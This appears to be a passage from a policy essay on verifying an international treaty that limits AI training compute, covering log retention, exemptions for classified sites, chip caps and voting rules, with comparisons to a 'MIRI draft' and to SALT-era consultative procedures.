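**Shorter log retention.** A provider that kept its logs for a year when the agreement was signed now deletes them after a week to save on storage. This is the easiest of the four cases, because the clause sets a minimum of two years and allows no exemption. A provider that had always deleted its logs after a week would also have to keep them for two years.

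If inspectors arrived at the end of the year at a site with 50,000 H100s and found only a week of logs, about 98 percent of the year's 438 million chip-hours would be unrecorded, enough for more than 600 training runs of 10^24 FLOP. The clause makes deleting the logs a clear violation, but it can't recover them. A government hiding a forbidden run might therefore prefer to admit to the deletion, which is the lesser offense. To discourage this, the agreement could let inspectors treat unrecorded chip-hours as possible training and demand other evidence, such as customers' bills.

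If an intelligence agency ran 10,000 H100s in a classified building that foreign inspectors may not search, the model clause would let it keep its work secret as long as it allowed a chip count, a power meter and checks on the cables. The count and the meter would prove very little, because the site could perform 10^24 FLOP in three days while drawing its normal amount of power.

The parties could instead cap the number of chips at classified sites to keep training runs there below the limit. At 40 percent of peak speed, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so 79 of them would take a year to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. No major power would accept a cap that low. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, as two of the other proposals suggest, the cap could be about 79,000 chips, which might be negotiable. An exemption for classified sites is therefore much easier to combine with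 the higher limit.

Under a low limit, the best remaining evidence is that the cables are too slow for joint training. But someone would have to enter the building to check them, and the agency might rearrange them afterwards. If the agency refused both the visit and permanent seals, the model clause, like the MIRI draft, would require it to switch the chips off. A government that considered the site vital would probably refuse to do so, however the clause was worded.

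### What a consultative body would have to decide

A body like the SCC would first have to decide whether an unlisted measure impedes verification. A new kind of cooling system, for example, might unintentionally hide heat from infrared cameras. The body would also have to judge whether substitute evidence was good enough, whether a change enlarged an old measure or merely repaired it, and how quickly a large site had to replace a broken meter.

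The negotiators should answer some of these questions before the agreement takes effect. The SCC's dismantling procedures succeeded, but the two governments signed them more than two years after SALT I. The computing needed for a given AI capability would fall by about nine-tenths in that time, at the threefold annual improvement that the MIRI draft's researchers cite. Graybeal's warning about postponed problems therefore applies even more strongly to AI, and the negotiators should at least agree on the first Annex themselves.

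Voting rules could undo careful drafting. The MIRI draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, far faster than anything in the dispute over the Minuteman shelters. But a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The companion draft requires only a majority, but in a council of two that still means both members. The model clause avoids some of these votes because an exemption ends automatically when the evidence stops.

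The body would also need modest remedies. Under the MIRI draft, the council can order extra monitoring, make a state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend measures that may include military force. Force may be a credible last resort against a secret project to build superintelligence, but it would be out of proportion to an unreported roof. For example, switching off the affected chips until the evidence is available again would protect the training limit while the two governments argued about whether the exemption applied.
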